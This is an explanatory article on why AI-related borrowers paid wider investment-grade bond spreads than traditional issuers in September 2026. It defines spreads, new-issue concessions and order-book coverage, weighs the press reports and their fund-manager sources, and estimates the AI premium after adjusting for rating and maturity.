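# The September 2026 split in the investment-grade bond market between AI issuers and traditional borrowers

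## What are investment-grade bonds, credit spreads and concessions?

In September 2026 the US market for highly rated corporate bonds split in two. Companies borrowing to pay for artificial intelligence, mostly for data centres and the chips inside them, had to offer investors extra yield, while banks, insurers and industrial companies borrowed easily and cheaply. KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters story of 22 September 2026, put the average spread at around 115 basis points for AI-related borrowers, against 78 for the broader market.

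A corporate bond is a loan to a company, split into pieces that investors can trade. The company pays a fixed rate of interest (the coupon) and repays the full sum on a set date (the maturity). Until then, the bond's price changes as investors buy and sell it. The yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to maturity. Because the coupon is fixed, a lower price means a higher yield.

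A bond's duration measures how much its price falls when its yield rises. A ten-year bond with a 5% coupon has a duration of about 8, so a one-percentage-point rise in its yield lowers its price by roughly 8%. Longer bonds generally have higher durations, so their prices fall more for the same rise in yield.

Rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. The SEC's *The ABCs of Credit Ratings* explains that these grades come from third parties, not from the borrower or the regulator. S&P's grades run from AAA down through AA, A, BBB and lower, with pluses and minuses in between. The lowest investment-grade rating is BBB- at S&P and Baa3 at Moody's. S&P ratings of BB+ and below are speculative grade, also known as high yield.

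Investors price corporate bonds by their spread, which is the extra yield over US government bonds, called Treasuries, that investors treat as free of default risk. If a ten-year Treasury yields 4.00% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5.00%, the spread is one percentage point, or 100 basis points (bp). Traders call a low spread tight and a high one wide. When Treasury yields rise, borrowing costs rise for every company, but the spread excludes that effect.

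### What the spread pays for

Expected losses from default explain little of the spread on investment-grade bonds. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) gives average one-year default rates since 1981 of 0.02% for AA borrowers, 0.05% for A and 0.14% for BBB. If bondholders lose 60 cents on the dollar when a company defaults, which is a plausible assumption, the expected loss is about 8 bp a year on a BBB bond (0.14% times 0.6) and about 1 bp on an AA bond.

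Those figures cover only one year, so they understate the risk of long bonds, because a company's rating can fall for years before it defaults. Even so, actual spreads are much higher. *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao, 2026) reports an average spread at sale of 134 bp for 2,955 investment-grade bonds sold between October 2019 and December 2023, just under half of them rated BBB.

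Part of the remainder compensates investors for uncertainty about the losses, because defaults bunch together in certain years. S&P Global Ratings counted 14 defaults among investment-grade borrowers in 2008 and 11 in 2009, but none in 2021 or 2022. Sheridan (2026), citing later S&P figures, notes that no company defaulted in 2025 while it held an investment-grade rating. An investor who expects to lose 8 bp a year on average could still lose far more in a year when everything else in the portfolio is also falling, and wants to be paid for that risk.

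Another part of the spread compensates investors for the difficulty of reselling the bond. Treasuries trade constantly, while the owner of a corporate bond may have to accept a lower price to sell quickly. *The Global Credit Spread Puzzle* (Huang, Nozawa and Shi, 2025) tested two standard models of pure default risk in eight developed economies and found that both tended to predict investment-grade spreads that were too low. A model that also accounted for how easily investors can resell their bonds came closer to actual spreads. An older estimate by Longstaff, Mithal and Neis, cited in *Quantifying Liquidity*, attributes about half of the spread on AAA and AA bonds to factors other than default, compared with about 30% for BBB bonds. A wide spread on a very highly rated borrower's bonds is therefore, on its own, fairly weak evidence that investors are worried about default.

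What a company pays to borrow also depends on how much similar debt is on offer. A fund may be happy with a borrower and still not want to buy its bonds for a fourth time this year. To sell the extra amount, the company has to persuade existing holders to own more than they planned, or find new ones, and either way it pays more. Hotchkiss and colleagues found that demand for larger offerings responds less to yield, so a given increase in yield brings in proportionally fewer extra orders. They suggest that a big sale needs more investors and that capital is slow to move. The portfolio managers in the KSL story gave much the same account of the AI borrowers in September 2026. They said they were worried about the volume of borrowing and how hard it was to predict, rather than about default.

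A bond's spread combines all of this in one number. The prices of credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that insure against a borrower's default, provide a second measure of credit risk. A glut of a company's bonds can also move its CDS prices, but less than it moves the bonds' spreads.

### One day of a bond sale

Harrow Pumps is an invented company rated A. Its existing bonds mature in about ten years and trade at a spread of 90 bp. Harrow wants to borrow another $1 billion for ten years. The ten-year Treasury yields 4.00%.

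Large US companies usually complete a bond sale in a single day. In the morning, Harrow's banks announce *initial price talk* of 125 bp, the spread they first suggest to investors. Nobody expects the bond to sell at a spread that high. Hotchkiss and colleagues explain that banks deliberately start high to build momentum and make sure that orders exceed the amount for sale.

Over the next few hours, fund managers and insurers send in their bids. The total is the *order book*, and by late morning Harrow's stands at $5 billion. Dividing that by the $1 billion on offer gives a *coverage* of 5 times.

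Because demand is so strong, the banks cut the spread to 100 bp, which is called tightening. Some investors who wanted the bond at 125 bp do not want it at 100 bp, so they withdraw or reduce their bids. The book shrinks to $4 billion, so coverage falls to 4 times. Harrow's deal is close to typical. In the 2019–2023 sample, the average bond opened at 159 bp and finished at 134 bp. Its book peaked at 4.4 times the amount on offer, then shrank by about 19%. Each basis point of tightening reduced the book by roughly 0.8%.

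In the afternoon the banks fix the final terms and share out the bonds. Harrow pays 4.00% plus 100 bp, so 5.00%. Its old bonds trade at 90 bp. The difference is the *new-issue concession*:

100 bp − 90 bp = 10 bp

On $1 billion, that comes to $1 million a year, or $10 million over the life of the bond. Harrow pays this to sell a lot of debt at once instead of waiting for buyers. The 25 bp of tightening was not a real saving for Harrow, because the banks chose the starting point themselves. Some borrowers in Europe have begun to treat tightening as a mark of success, but their banks have a low opinion of the idea, according to GlobalCapital's *Picking a vintage bond syndication from a duffer*.

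If the new bond first trades at 97 bp, its yield has dropped by 3 bp. With a duration of 8, its price has risen by about 0.24%, a gain of $2.4 million for the buyers. Hotchkiss and colleagues call this gain underpricing and find that it averaged 2.5 bp of yield, after adjusting for moves in the wider market. The concession is different because it compares the new bond with the borrower's older bonds rather than with its own first trades. If Harrow's bond had instead opened at 105 bp, the buyers would have had a loss of 0.4%, and they would probably remember it the next time Harrow came to borrow.

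Big borrowers often sell several bonds on the same day, such as a five-year, a ten-year and a thirty-year. Each bond is called a *tranche* and has its own spread, order book and concession, so a sale can go well in one tranche and badly in another.

### Wide spreads, large concessions and weak order books

News reports tend to run these together as signs that a deal "struggled". They measure different things, and a deal can have any one of them without the other two, as in these invented cases:

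| Invented deal | Spread on old bonds | Spread on new bond | Concession | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB company, wide spread only | 180 bp | 182 bp | 2 bp | 4 times |
| AA company, large concession only | 50 bp | 70 bp | 20 bp | 4 times |
| AA company, weak order book only | 50 bp | 52 bp | 2 bp | 1.4 times |

Investors know the BBB company's risk well and settled long ago on the return they require for holding its debt, so they will buy more at almost the same price. The first AA company offered a large discount and attracted many orders. The second insisted on a small discount and sold all its bonds, though orders only slightly exceeded the amount on offer.

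A new bond can have high coverage even when market conditions are poor. When Covid hit in early 2020, new investment-grade bonds sold at unusually large discounts to their first trades, and order books were exceptionally big. Hotchkiss and colleagues attribute this to investors becoming less responsive to price, which meant that a few cancelled orders or quick resales could have pushed a new bond below its sale price. To guard against this, banks offered higher yields to attract more orders.

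The AI borrowers' figures from 2026 need the same care, because neither concessions nor coverage measures how wide the spread was. In Goldman Sachs' podcast *How AI Debt Is Reshaping the Credit Market* (2026), recorded on 3 August, Zach Ablon, the head of the bank's credit sales desk, said concessions had risen from two or three basis points to as much as 20 on one very large deal. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout*, published two days later, gives average coverage of 3.5 to 4.5 times for the largest technology borrowers in the first half of the year, and 1.4 times for the first surprise deal of the second half.

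The concession can also understate the rise in a company's borrowing costs. Suppose investors hear that Harrow plans to borrow heavily all year. They sell its existing bonds in advance, and the spread on those bonds widens from 90 bp to 110 bp. Harrow then sells a new bond at a spread of 112 bp. The concession is only 2 bp, but the new bond's spread is 22 bp wider than the spread on Harrow's bonds before investors heard of the plan. A small concession may mean that demand is strong, or only that spreads had already widened in anticipation of the new supply.

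### Who counts as an AI issuer

The *hyperscalers* are the large operators of cloud data centres, the warehouses of computers that other businesses rent by the hour. J.P. Morgan Asset Management lists them as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The fund manager Vanguard uses the same five in the data behind Chief Investment Officer's *How AI-Related Debt is Changing the Bond Market*.

"AI issuer" is a much looser term. It can also include chip makers, data-centre developers and the special-purpose companies that own single sites, all of which borrow for the build-out. By early August, Goldman Sachs had counted nearly $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 across all kinds of credit market, and the hyperscalers accounted for only 40% of it. Which borrowers to include is a matter of judgement, and the banks' definitions differ widely.

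The five hyperscalers made up just under 3% of the investment-grade index before the build-out, and J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects them to pass 7% in 2027. Bloomberg's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025) reported that JPMorgan's analysts identified 75 companies with close ties to AI, including Apple and the electricity supplier Duke Energy, and calculated that they made up 14% of the market. MUFG's *Financing the AI Supercycle* (2025) counted all of the utilities, technology and electronics sectors and got about 18%. The dates and indices differ a little, but most of the gap between 3% and 18% comes from which companies are counted.

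Including the direct AI issuers can reverse the result of a comparison. BNN Bloomberg's *AI credit concerns playing out differently in investment grade and high yield* (2025) reports how Goldman Sachs compared AI-related bonds with other non-financial bonds over 2025. By early December, a basket of AI-related sectors that left out the direct AI issuers had beaten the other bonds by 15 bp. With those issuers included, the basket trailed by 70 bp.

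An *AI premium*, the extra spread that an AI issuer pays, therefore depends as much on what the issuers are compared with as on which issuers are included. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026) covers a group in which only Oracle and SpaceX, the rocket company, are rated BBB, while the rest are rated between A and AA. Higher-rated companies normally pay lower spreads than the market average, so an AA borrower whose spread matches that average pays no premium over the market but a sizeable one over other AA borrowers.

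## What did the September 2026 reports say, and what were they based on?

Three publications described the split on 22 September 2026, but only two had done interviews. Gertrude Chavez-Dreyfuss wrote one of those two accounts for the news agency Reuters, and the Utah news site KSL and at least one Canadian broadcaster republished it that morning. Debbie Carlson wrote the other for Chief Investment Officer, a trade magazine for institutional investors. The Swedish business site Realtid summarised the Reuters story that evening.

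### Two sets of interviews

In the version of the story that KSL carried, Chavez-Dreyfuss wrote that buyers were wary of bonds from AI-related companies but were bidding eagerly for bonds from "traditional" issuers, meaning financial and industrial firms. (Bond investors usually call any company industrial if it is neither a financial firm nor a utility, so the term includes drug makers.) The evidence of this wariness is average spreads, Alphabet's August bond sale and the views of several fund managers. The story gives less evidence of strong demand for traditional issuers' bonds: one large sale by the insurance broker Aon, a general statement that deals outside AI were often heavily oversubscribed, and a remark from Loren Moran of Wellington Management that recent acquisition financings in pharmaceuticals and insurance had needed little or no concession.

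Johannes Stenlund's Realtid article, *Investerare har börjat kräva rabatt på AI-obligationer* ("Investors have begun to demand a discount on AI bonds") (Stenlund, 2026), credits Reuters and links to its report. Stenlund repeated the agency's figures for spreads, total borrowing and Aon's orders, and quoted no fund manager. In the Reuters report, Lon Erickson, a portfolio manager at Thornburg, says that Meta's and Alphabet's bonds trade at wider spreads than those of similarly rated companies. Stenlund stated this as fact, without attributing it to Erickson. Stenlund also gave the two average spreads without their separate sources, so they look as if they came from one dataset. Readers of both articles could easily take the second as confirmation of the first, but both are based on the same Reuters reporting.

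Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* counts as a second independent report, because Carlson spoke to different people, chiefly John Queen of Capital Group and Matt Brill of Invesco, and used different data. Queen described "a tale of two markets", in which most investment-grade spreads outside the hyperscalers were still historically low. Carlson garbles Queen's point about the hyperscalers, writing that their spreads are "wider than U.S. Treasurys". A spread is already measured against Treasuries, so this would be true of almost any corporate bond. Queen presumably meant that hyperscaler spreads had widened while the others had not.

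Carlson's article therefore supports Reuters' report that AI issuers paid more while spreads elsewhere stayed low. But only Reuters provides evidence of strong bidding for new bonds, which can't be inferred from low spreads on existing ones.

### Vanguard counted bonds, not spreads

On 24 September, Chief Investment Officer followed up with *By the Numbers*, a page of charts that Amy Resnick compiled from Vanguard's data. The five hyperscalers sold $93.3 billion of bonds in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Their share of new US investment-grade bonds rose from 2% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 11% in 2026. In her heading, Resnick described their borrowing as growing from a "rounding error" into a "market driver", which slightly overstates the change, because the same five companies had also reached 6% in 2022. Another chart shows their capital spending rising from $416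 billion in 2025 to a forecast $777 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

Carlson had used the same research two days earlier, from Baynes (2026), in *Economics and markets*, a Vanguard commentary of 19 August. The magazine's two pages are therefore not independent sources on volumes. Baynes did not measure any gap between AI issuers and other borrowers, and emphasized almost the opposite of the September reports: spreads were near historic lows, and investors were getting little compensation for lending so much to so few companies. Baynes advised readers to monitor concessions and order-book coverage on large AI deals, and to compare hyperscaler spreads with those of the wider technology sector. These are sensible checks for anyone looking for a split, but the September articles contain very little of that information.

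Reuters reported, according to the KSL text, that Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to sell $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than in 2026. Chavez-Dreyfuss also cited figures from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group, showing that all US corporate borrowing totaled $1.9 trillion through August 2026, up 30% from the year before. The two growth rates are hard to compare because one is a forecast for 2027 and the other covers the first eight months of 2026.

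The trade group's figure, a 30% rise to $1.9 trillion, is an increase of about $440 billion. The hyperscalers' bond sales up to the end of July equal less than a third of that increase. Chip makers and data-centre companies account for some of the remainder, but other companies were probably borrowing more too. Breckinridge's *Latest Media Coverage* lists a Bloomberg article of 10 August in which Nick Elfner, the fund manager's co-head of research, discussed a record pace of investment-grade issuance and the broad mix of companies taking part. This is slightly at odds with Chavez-Dreyfuss's description of Aon's bonds as "scarcer". They may have been scarce compared with Alphabet's, but investors who wanted to avoid AI had plenty of bonds to choose from.

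### Averages, deals and opinions

The averages of 115 bp and 78 bp are the only market-wide comparison of spreads in the September coverage. The KSL text attributes the AI figure to Goldman Sachs and the market figure to ICE BofA, a family of bond indices. Chavez-Dreyfuss did not list the companies in Goldman's group or give a date for either figure. The broader market also includes AI issuers, so the difference between the two figures is not the difference between AI and traditional borrowers.

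The two named deals contrast vividly, but the story describes them with different measures. For Alphabet, it cites a research note from the bank BNY, whose analysts described a large concession. For Aon, it gives the size of the order book. A useful comparison would use the same measure for both deals, either concession or coverage. Aon's 30-year tranche tightened by 35 bp during the sale, but that depends partly on how high the banks set the initial price talk. Moran's comment that insurance deals need little concession may well refer to Aon, which would help the comparison, but the story does not connect the two.

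Most of the remaining evidence consists of what investors and strategists told the reporters or had written elsewhere:

| Person | Role | Report | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colby Stilson | Head of fixed income, Brown Advisory | KSL | Is "very selective" about hyperscaler debt |
| Loren Moran | Portfolio manager, Wellington Management | KSL | Sees buyers looking outside the hyperscalers |
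| Lon Erickson | Portfolio manager, Thornburg | KSL | Sees Meta and Alphabet trading wider than similarly rated companies |
| Russell Brownback | Deputy chief investment officer for global fixed income, BlackRock | KSL | Sees some AA deals priced close to BBB spreads |
| Nick Elfner | Co-head of research, Breckinridge | KSL | Reports weaker demand for some hyperscaler sales, and poor trading afterwards |
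| Marty Fridson | Publisher, *Income Securities Investor* | KSL | Wrote about trading in Oracle's debt |
| John Queen | Portfolio manager, Capital Group | Chief Investment Officer | Sees "a tale of two markets" |
| Matt Brill | Head of investment grade credit, Invesco | Chief Investment Officer | Calls the supply "too much of a good thing" |
| Torsten Slok | Chief economist, Apollo | Chief Investment Officer | Wrote that investors were reassessing hyperscalers' credit |
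| Ally Betancourt | Head of US credit strategy, J.P. Morgan Private Bank | Chief Investment Officer | Wrote that worries about credit quality may be overblown |

The best corroboration in the set comes from Brownback and Queen, who work for rival firms and spoke to different reporters but gave nearly the same account. Brownback described AA borrowers selling bonds at close to BBB spreads. Queen told Carlson that some bonds from AA and A borrowers traded at BBB or even speculative-grade BB levels. Neither named a bond, so there is no way to check how common such prices were, or whether the BB cases were more than one or two unusual deals.

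Slok and Betancourt disagreed about whether the borrowers' credit was getting worse. Carlson took both views from published notes and did not resolve the disagreement.

### What the buyers stood to gain

Most of the people in the table work for firms that buy these bonds, and a buyer with cash to invest gains when yields go up. Fund managers who tell reporters that AI companies will have to pay more are therefore, to some extent, negotiating. Some were fairly open about their interest in higher yields. Erickson told Reuters, in the story on KSL, that many investors were holding back cash to buy hyperscaler debt later if spreads widened further. Queen similarly reasoned that even if the bonds were a good deal now, they would be a better one later.

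Their interests differ, though. Funds that already own hyperscaler bonds lose money when spreads widen, so they have a motive to reassure people about default risk, while new buyers have a motive to complain about supply. A firm that owns these bonds and also has new cash to invest can do both, which is roughly what the managers in the Reuters story did.

BlackRock has also been on the borrowing side. *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮*, an August article by 李 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, drew on Bloomberg's reporting to describe how BlackRock raised $12.5 billion for a Meta data-centre project. BlackRock reportedly had to offer a larger concession to attract long-term investors. By October the firm was an enthusiastic lender. In *贝莱德：AI债券机会胜过长期美债*, also for Wallstreetcn, 张 reported that Rick Rieder, BlackRock's chief investment officer for global fixed income, spoke of reviewing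 AI financings all weekend and taking part in some. Rieder was pleased to find a portfolio of short-dated, A-rated debt yielding about 7%, a yield he had waited most of his career for.

Other firms in the September articles had business in this market too. Apollo, where Slok works, signed an equipment-financing lease of about $40 billion with SpaceX in October, as 张 reported. J.P. Morgan, whose private bank employs Betancourt, helped sell the bonds for BlackRock's Meta project.

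The managers' accounts may still be true. The managers are about the best sources on whether buyers wanted more yield, because they are the buyers, but they are less reliable on why buyers wanted it and how large the premium should be.

### Missing names and adjustments

Neither Chavez-Dreyfuss nor Carlson listed the premium each AI issuer paid or adjusted for rating or maturity. The two adjustments would probably have opposite effects. Adjusting for rating would make the hyperscalers' premium look larger, because most of them are highly rated. Adjusting for maturity would probably make it look smaller, because they have sold a lot of very long bonds, which usually carry wider spreads than short ones from the same company. Baynes mentions substantial borrowing at 30 years and beyond, including one 100-year bond. Some of the difference between 115 bp and 78 bp may therefore come from maturity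 rather than AI.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026), from early August, compares the spreads of the five hyperscalers with an index of AA-rated bonds. Since the start of 2025, all of them except Oracle, including Alphabet and Meta, had traded at or below the index's spread. This seems to conflict with Erickson's statement, seven weeks later, that Alphabet and Meta had consistently traded wider than similarly rated companies. Spreads may have changed in between, or Erickson may have been thinking of longer bonds or a narrower group of peers. The Reuters story does not give enough detail to tell.

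Better comparisons already existed. In BlackRock's *Credit Currents* of 12 August, Bly and Sweeney (2026) subtracted the spread on a single Bloomberg index from the hyperscalers' spreads, both with and without Oracle and SpaceX. They found that hyperscaler spreads had widened relative to the index. Their method still compares hyperscalers with the whole market and doesn't adjust for rating, but readers can see what is being compared.

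The AI side of the split had already been reported before September. On 5 August, J.P. Morgan Asset Management noted that technology spreads were wider than those of the broad investment-grade market, after long being narrower. An earlier CTV News article, *US corporate AI debt surge tests investor limits as fatigue emerges*, quoted Neil Sutherland of the fund manager Schroders on signs of "indigestion" in technology spreads. Much like the September reports, it described managers who were comfortable with the companies' credit but demanded higher yields to absorb so many bonds.

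The new claim in the September coverage was that investors were bidding eagerly for bonds from non-AI borrowers, but this claim has the least evidence behind it. Aon, one of the examples, is a broker rather than a manufacturer or a bank. Moran mentioned drug-company financings without naming the companies, and the coverage says little else about individual industrial deals. Brill also questioned whether the two markets are really separate, telling Chief Investment Officer that AI spending supports banks, utilities and industrial companies, and that nobody really knows what their credit would look like without it.

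## How large was the gap between AI issuers and the rest of the market?

The September coverage put the average spread at about 115 bp for AI-related issuers and 78 bp for the whole investment-grade market, a gap of 37 bp. Investors in AI bonds were therefore earning almost half as much again for taking credit risk as investors who held the whole market. On $25 billion of new debt, the extra cost to the borrower is:

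$25 billion × 0.37% = $92.5 million a year

An extra 37 bp costs a large borrower a lot of money but adds little to its interest bill in percentage terms. The average investment-grade yield peaked at 6.03% on 2 October, according to *Investment Grade Bond Market Outlook* (2026). At 6%, a company pays $1.5 billion a year on $25 billion of debt, so another 37 bp adds about $93 million, or 6%. John Queen of Capital Group questioned in *Chief Investment Officer* whether AI companies would care about another 50 or 100 bp if they expect to earn 30% to 50% on their investment.

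A wider spread matters more to existing bondholders than to the company, because their bonds lose value immediately, while the company pays the wider spread only when it sells new debt. If the spread on bonds with a duration of 8 widens by 37 bp, their price falls by about 3%, or roughly $740 million on $25 billion of bonds.

### Which companies are in Goldman's group?

Goldman Sachs's list of companies is not public. In the story on KSL, the 115 bp figure follows a sentence about hyperscalers, data-centre operators and chip-related borrowers, so the group probably includes more than the five hyperscalers.

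Goldman's staff define AI issuers differently. Jeffrey Papai, a credit sales trader, counted nine companies in an October note that 张 reported: Oracle, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, AMD, Super Micro and Broadcom. Amanda Lynam, a credit strategist, counted only the five hyperscalers when adding up bond sales in November, as 张 reported. Papai also mentioned a Goldman "AI credit basket", which may be the source of the 115 bp figure, but coverage of the note does not list the basket's members.

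The size of the gap also depends on how Goldman averaged the spreads. The St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED page *ICE BofA BBB US Corporate Index Option-Adjusted Spread* (2026) explains that ICE weights each bond by its market value. If Goldman instead gave every company equal weight, one troubled borrower could account for most of the gap. For example, four companies at 80 bp and a fifth at 255 bp would also average 115 bp, even though the first four would be paying almost exactly the market rate.

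ICE's spreads are also "option-adjusted", meaning ICE removes the value of any right the company has to repay early. Goldman may not make this adjustment, but it usually changes the spread on ordinary investment-grade bonds by only a few basis points.

The market side of the comparison is less uncertain. Lynam gave the investment-grade market's widest spread in March as 93 bp, and Convex (2026), a market-data site, shows the ICE BofA index at the same level late that month. Goldman therefore probably uses the ICE index or a very similar one to measure the market. The missing dates also matter little here, because Papai found that the market's average spread widened by 1 bp between 15 August and 15 October.

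### Taking the AI bonds out of the market average

Because the market average of 78 bp includes AI bonds, the 37 bp gap is too small. If AI bonds make up a share *w* of the market, the average is a blend of the two parts:

index = w × AI + (1 − w) × rest

Rearranging gives the spread on everything else:

rest = (index − w × AI) / (1 − w)

For an illustrative *w*, take the technology sector. It accounted for $805 billion of the $7.5 trillion Bloomberg US corporate index in August, according to Chief Investment Officer's *AI Debt Issuance Taking Up More Room in Bond Indexes*, or 10.7%. Then:

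rest = (78 − 0.107 × 115) / 0.893 ≈ 74 bp

The gap rises from 37 bp to about 41 bp. On $25 billion of debt, this raises the annual cost of the gap from $92.5 million to roughly $104 million.

The technology sector is only a rough stand-in for AI issuers, since it includes companies with little to do with the build-out and leaves out the utilities that supply the electricity. But the corrected gap does not depend much on which companies are counted. It is 37 bp divided by (1 − *w*), where *w* is the AI issuers' share of the index. Parametric's *How AI Spending Is Reshaping Corporate Bonds* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' share at 4.3% at the end of July, which gives a gap of 39 bp. JPMorgan's analysts counted 75 companies in 2025 and got a share of 14%, which gives a gap of 43 bp.

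A bigger problem is that the formula works only if both averages draw on the same pool of bonds. Goldman's group could include bonds that ICE leaves out of its index, such as some privately placed debt from data-centre projects. Those bonds would raise the AI average but not the market average, so the formula would subtract too much.

Papai's October note provides a way to check the result without knowing who is in Goldman's group. Papai removed the nine companies from the investment-grade index and found that the spread on the remaining bonds was 2 to 2.5 bp lower than the spread on the full index. The nine made up slightly more than 6% of the index by value. For such a small share to move the average that far, their own spreads must have been much wider than the rest:

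2 bp / 0.06 ≈ 33 bp  
2.5 bp / 0.06 ≈ 42 bp

The nine companies' bonds traded roughly 33 to 42 bp wider than the rest of the market. The headline figures imply a similar gap. At a spread of 115 bp and a 6% share of the market, AI bonds would add 2.4 bp to the average spread, which is within Papai's range. Both calculations rely on Goldman's data, so they are not fully independent, but they use different methods and at least one has a published list of companies. A year earlier, removing the same companies made the average spread slightly wider, because their spreads were then tighter than the rest of the market's.

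The fund manager PIMCO also compared the market with and without the hyperscalers, using Bloomberg's index instead. A chart in PIMCO's *The Credit Market Lens* (2026), which runs to 4 August, shows the index without the five hyperscalers generally doing better over the year than the full index. Advisor Perspectives (2026), which republished the article, gives the hyperscalers' share as nearly 5%. PIMCO gave no figure for the gap, but its chart is evidence from outside Goldman that the gap ran in the same direction.

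### AI bonds have longer to run

BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* describes the hyperscalers as borrowing at long maturities far more than other issuers do, which accounts for some of their extra spread. It is hard to say how much longer their bonds are, because the available figures seem inconsistent. Papai's nine companies had just over 6% of the index's value but nearly 8% of its duration, so their average duration was about 1.3 times the market's. Parametric puts the hyperscalers at 4.3% of the index and 8.1% of its "duration risk", which would make their average duration 1.9 times the market's. But Papai's nine include all five hyperscalers, so they should account for more of the duration than the five alone. Parametric may have used a measure that multiplies duration by spread, as many bond managers do. If so, its higher number partly reflects the premium itself, and Papai's is the better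 guide to maturity.

The effect of maturity on spreads is clearer. *Investment Grade Bond Market Outlook* lists the ICE BofA averages for 16 November, when the whole market averaged 90 bp. Bonds with one to three years left averaged 61 bp, those with three to five years 80 bp, and those with five to seven years 93 bp. Every maturity band beyond seven years averaged 108 bp, including bonds with more than 15 years left.

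Spreads stopped rising with maturity after seven years, so maturity's effect on the AI group's average spread depends on the share of its bonds longer than that. The November averages are consistent with a share of about 40% for the market. If the share for AI bonds is two-thirds, which is a guess, maturity adds about 8 bp to their average spread. Scaled to September's lower spreads, that is about 7 bp.

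Even if every AI bond had more than seven years left, the adjustment for maturity would be only 18 bp, based on the November figures. The spring figures suggest a smaller one. YCharts' *US Corporate 7-10 Year Option-Adjusted Spread* (2026) puts seven-to-ten-year bonds at 89 bp in mid-May, when the whole market was close to its September level. That is 11 bp above September's market average. Maturity therefore explains part of the 37 bp, but probably less than half.

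The adjustment may also be slightly too large. The hyperscalers have sold so many long bonds that their premium raises the averages for long bonds, so subtracting the full effect of maturity also removes some of that premium.

### AI issuers have better ratings than the market

Ratings distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because most of the large AI issuers are rated between A and AA. Oracle and SpaceX, at BBB, are the main exceptions.

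The average spread on BBB bonds was 99 or 100 bp on every trading day from 1 to 7 September, according to FRED. The estimates below for A and AA bonds rely on readings from the spring and from November. The spring readings are the better guide because the overall market was much closer to its September level in the spring than in November.

| ICE BofA average | Spring 2026 | September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
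|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 49 bp (16 April) | about 55 bp (estimate) | 65 bp |
| A | 66 bp (7 May) | about 66 bp (estimate) | 74 bp |
| BBB | 92 bp (29 May, the low) | 99–100 bp | 112 bp |
| Whole investment-grade market | – | 78 bp | 90 bp |

The April figure comes from Convex's *AA Corporate OAS* (2026), and the May figure for A-rated bonds comes from YCharts' *US Corporate A Option-Adjusted Spread* (2026). The low for BBB bonds and all the November figures come from *Investment Grade Bond Market Outlook*.

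To match these to the AI group, one needs its mix of ratings. Oracle alone was 1.3% of the Bloomberg index in August, as Chief Investment Officer reported, and all five hyperscalers were nearly 5%, so Oracle was about a quarter of the five. Suppose, then, that a quarter of the AI group is BBB and the rest is split evenly between A and AA. An ordinary set of bonds with those ratings would have had an average spread of:

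0.25 × 99 + 0.375 × 66 + 0.375 × 55 ≈ 70 bp

The AI group's premium over that benchmark is 45 bp, or 38 bp after adding 7 bp to the benchmark for longer maturities.

| AI issuers (115 bp) compared with | Comparison spread | AI premium |
|---|---|---|
| Whole investment-grade market | 78 bp | 37 bp |
| Market without AI bonds | 74 bp | 41 bp |
| Bonds with a similar mix of ratings | 70 bp | 45 bp |
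| Bonds with similar ratings and maturities | 77 bp | 38 bp |

The fairest estimate is almost the same as the crude one because the adjustments for rating and maturity happen to nearly cancel out. A different mix of companies would change the result. The premium would be about 28 bp if half the group were BBB and about 48 bp if none of it were. On $25 billion of debt, that range is $70 million to $120 million a year in extra interest.

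The AA benchmark is also flawed because it includes the hyperscalers, so the AA average rises when their spreads widen. This may partly explain why AA spreads rose by a third between April and November, while A spreads rose by only about an eighth from early May. Without the hyperscalers, the benchmark would be lower and the premium somewhat larger.

### Were AA bonds priced like BBB bonds?

BlackRock's Russell Brownback said that some AA deals were priced close to BBB levels, and at first sight the averages more than support this. The typical AI bond had a spread of 115 bp, compared with 99 or 100 bp for the typical BBB bond, even though most of the large AI issuers have much better ratings.

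But the AI average includes BBB companies, which could account for much of the gap. The midpoint between the AA and BBB averages is about 77 bp, so an AA bond has to trade above that to be closer to BBB. If BBB companies make up a quarter of the group, the A and AA companies average more than 77 bp unless the BBB companies average more than about 230 bp. An average that high is possible, since the price of five-year CDS on Oracle's debt hit a record 261 bp in October, as 张 reported. CDS prices and bond spreads can differ, but the figure is high enough that Oracle could account for most of the gap.

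An August comparison on Advisor Perspectives supports this. In it, every hyperscaler except Oracle traded at or below the AA average. If that was still true in September, the typical Alphabet or Microsoft bond traded well below BBB levels.

Brownback's claim, however, was only about some deals and their pricing at sale, which includes the new-issue concession. An AA company whose existing bonds trade at 65 bp would pass the 77 bp halfway point by paying a 15 bp concession. For bonds with more than 15 years left, the halfway point would be near 92 bp, assuming their spreads were about 1.2 times the market average in September, as they were in November. Some large AI deals could easily have exceeded that too, so the claim is plausible.

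Pricing an AA company like a BBB one was also less dramatic than it sounds, because spreads in September were low and close together, with only about 45 bp between the AA and BBB averages. The halfway point of 77 bp was almost exactly the market average, so an AA company that paid the average spread was already about as close to BBB as to AA. The same pricing would have meant much more in April 2025, when markets were under strain and AA spreads peaked at 73 bp and BBB spreads at 149 bp, a difference of 76 bp.

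Queen's claim was stronger because it also covered AA and A bonds trading at BB levels. The part about BBB bonds is believable for the same reasons as Brownback's remark, except that a concession at sale does not explain it, because Queen was talking about bonds that were already trading.

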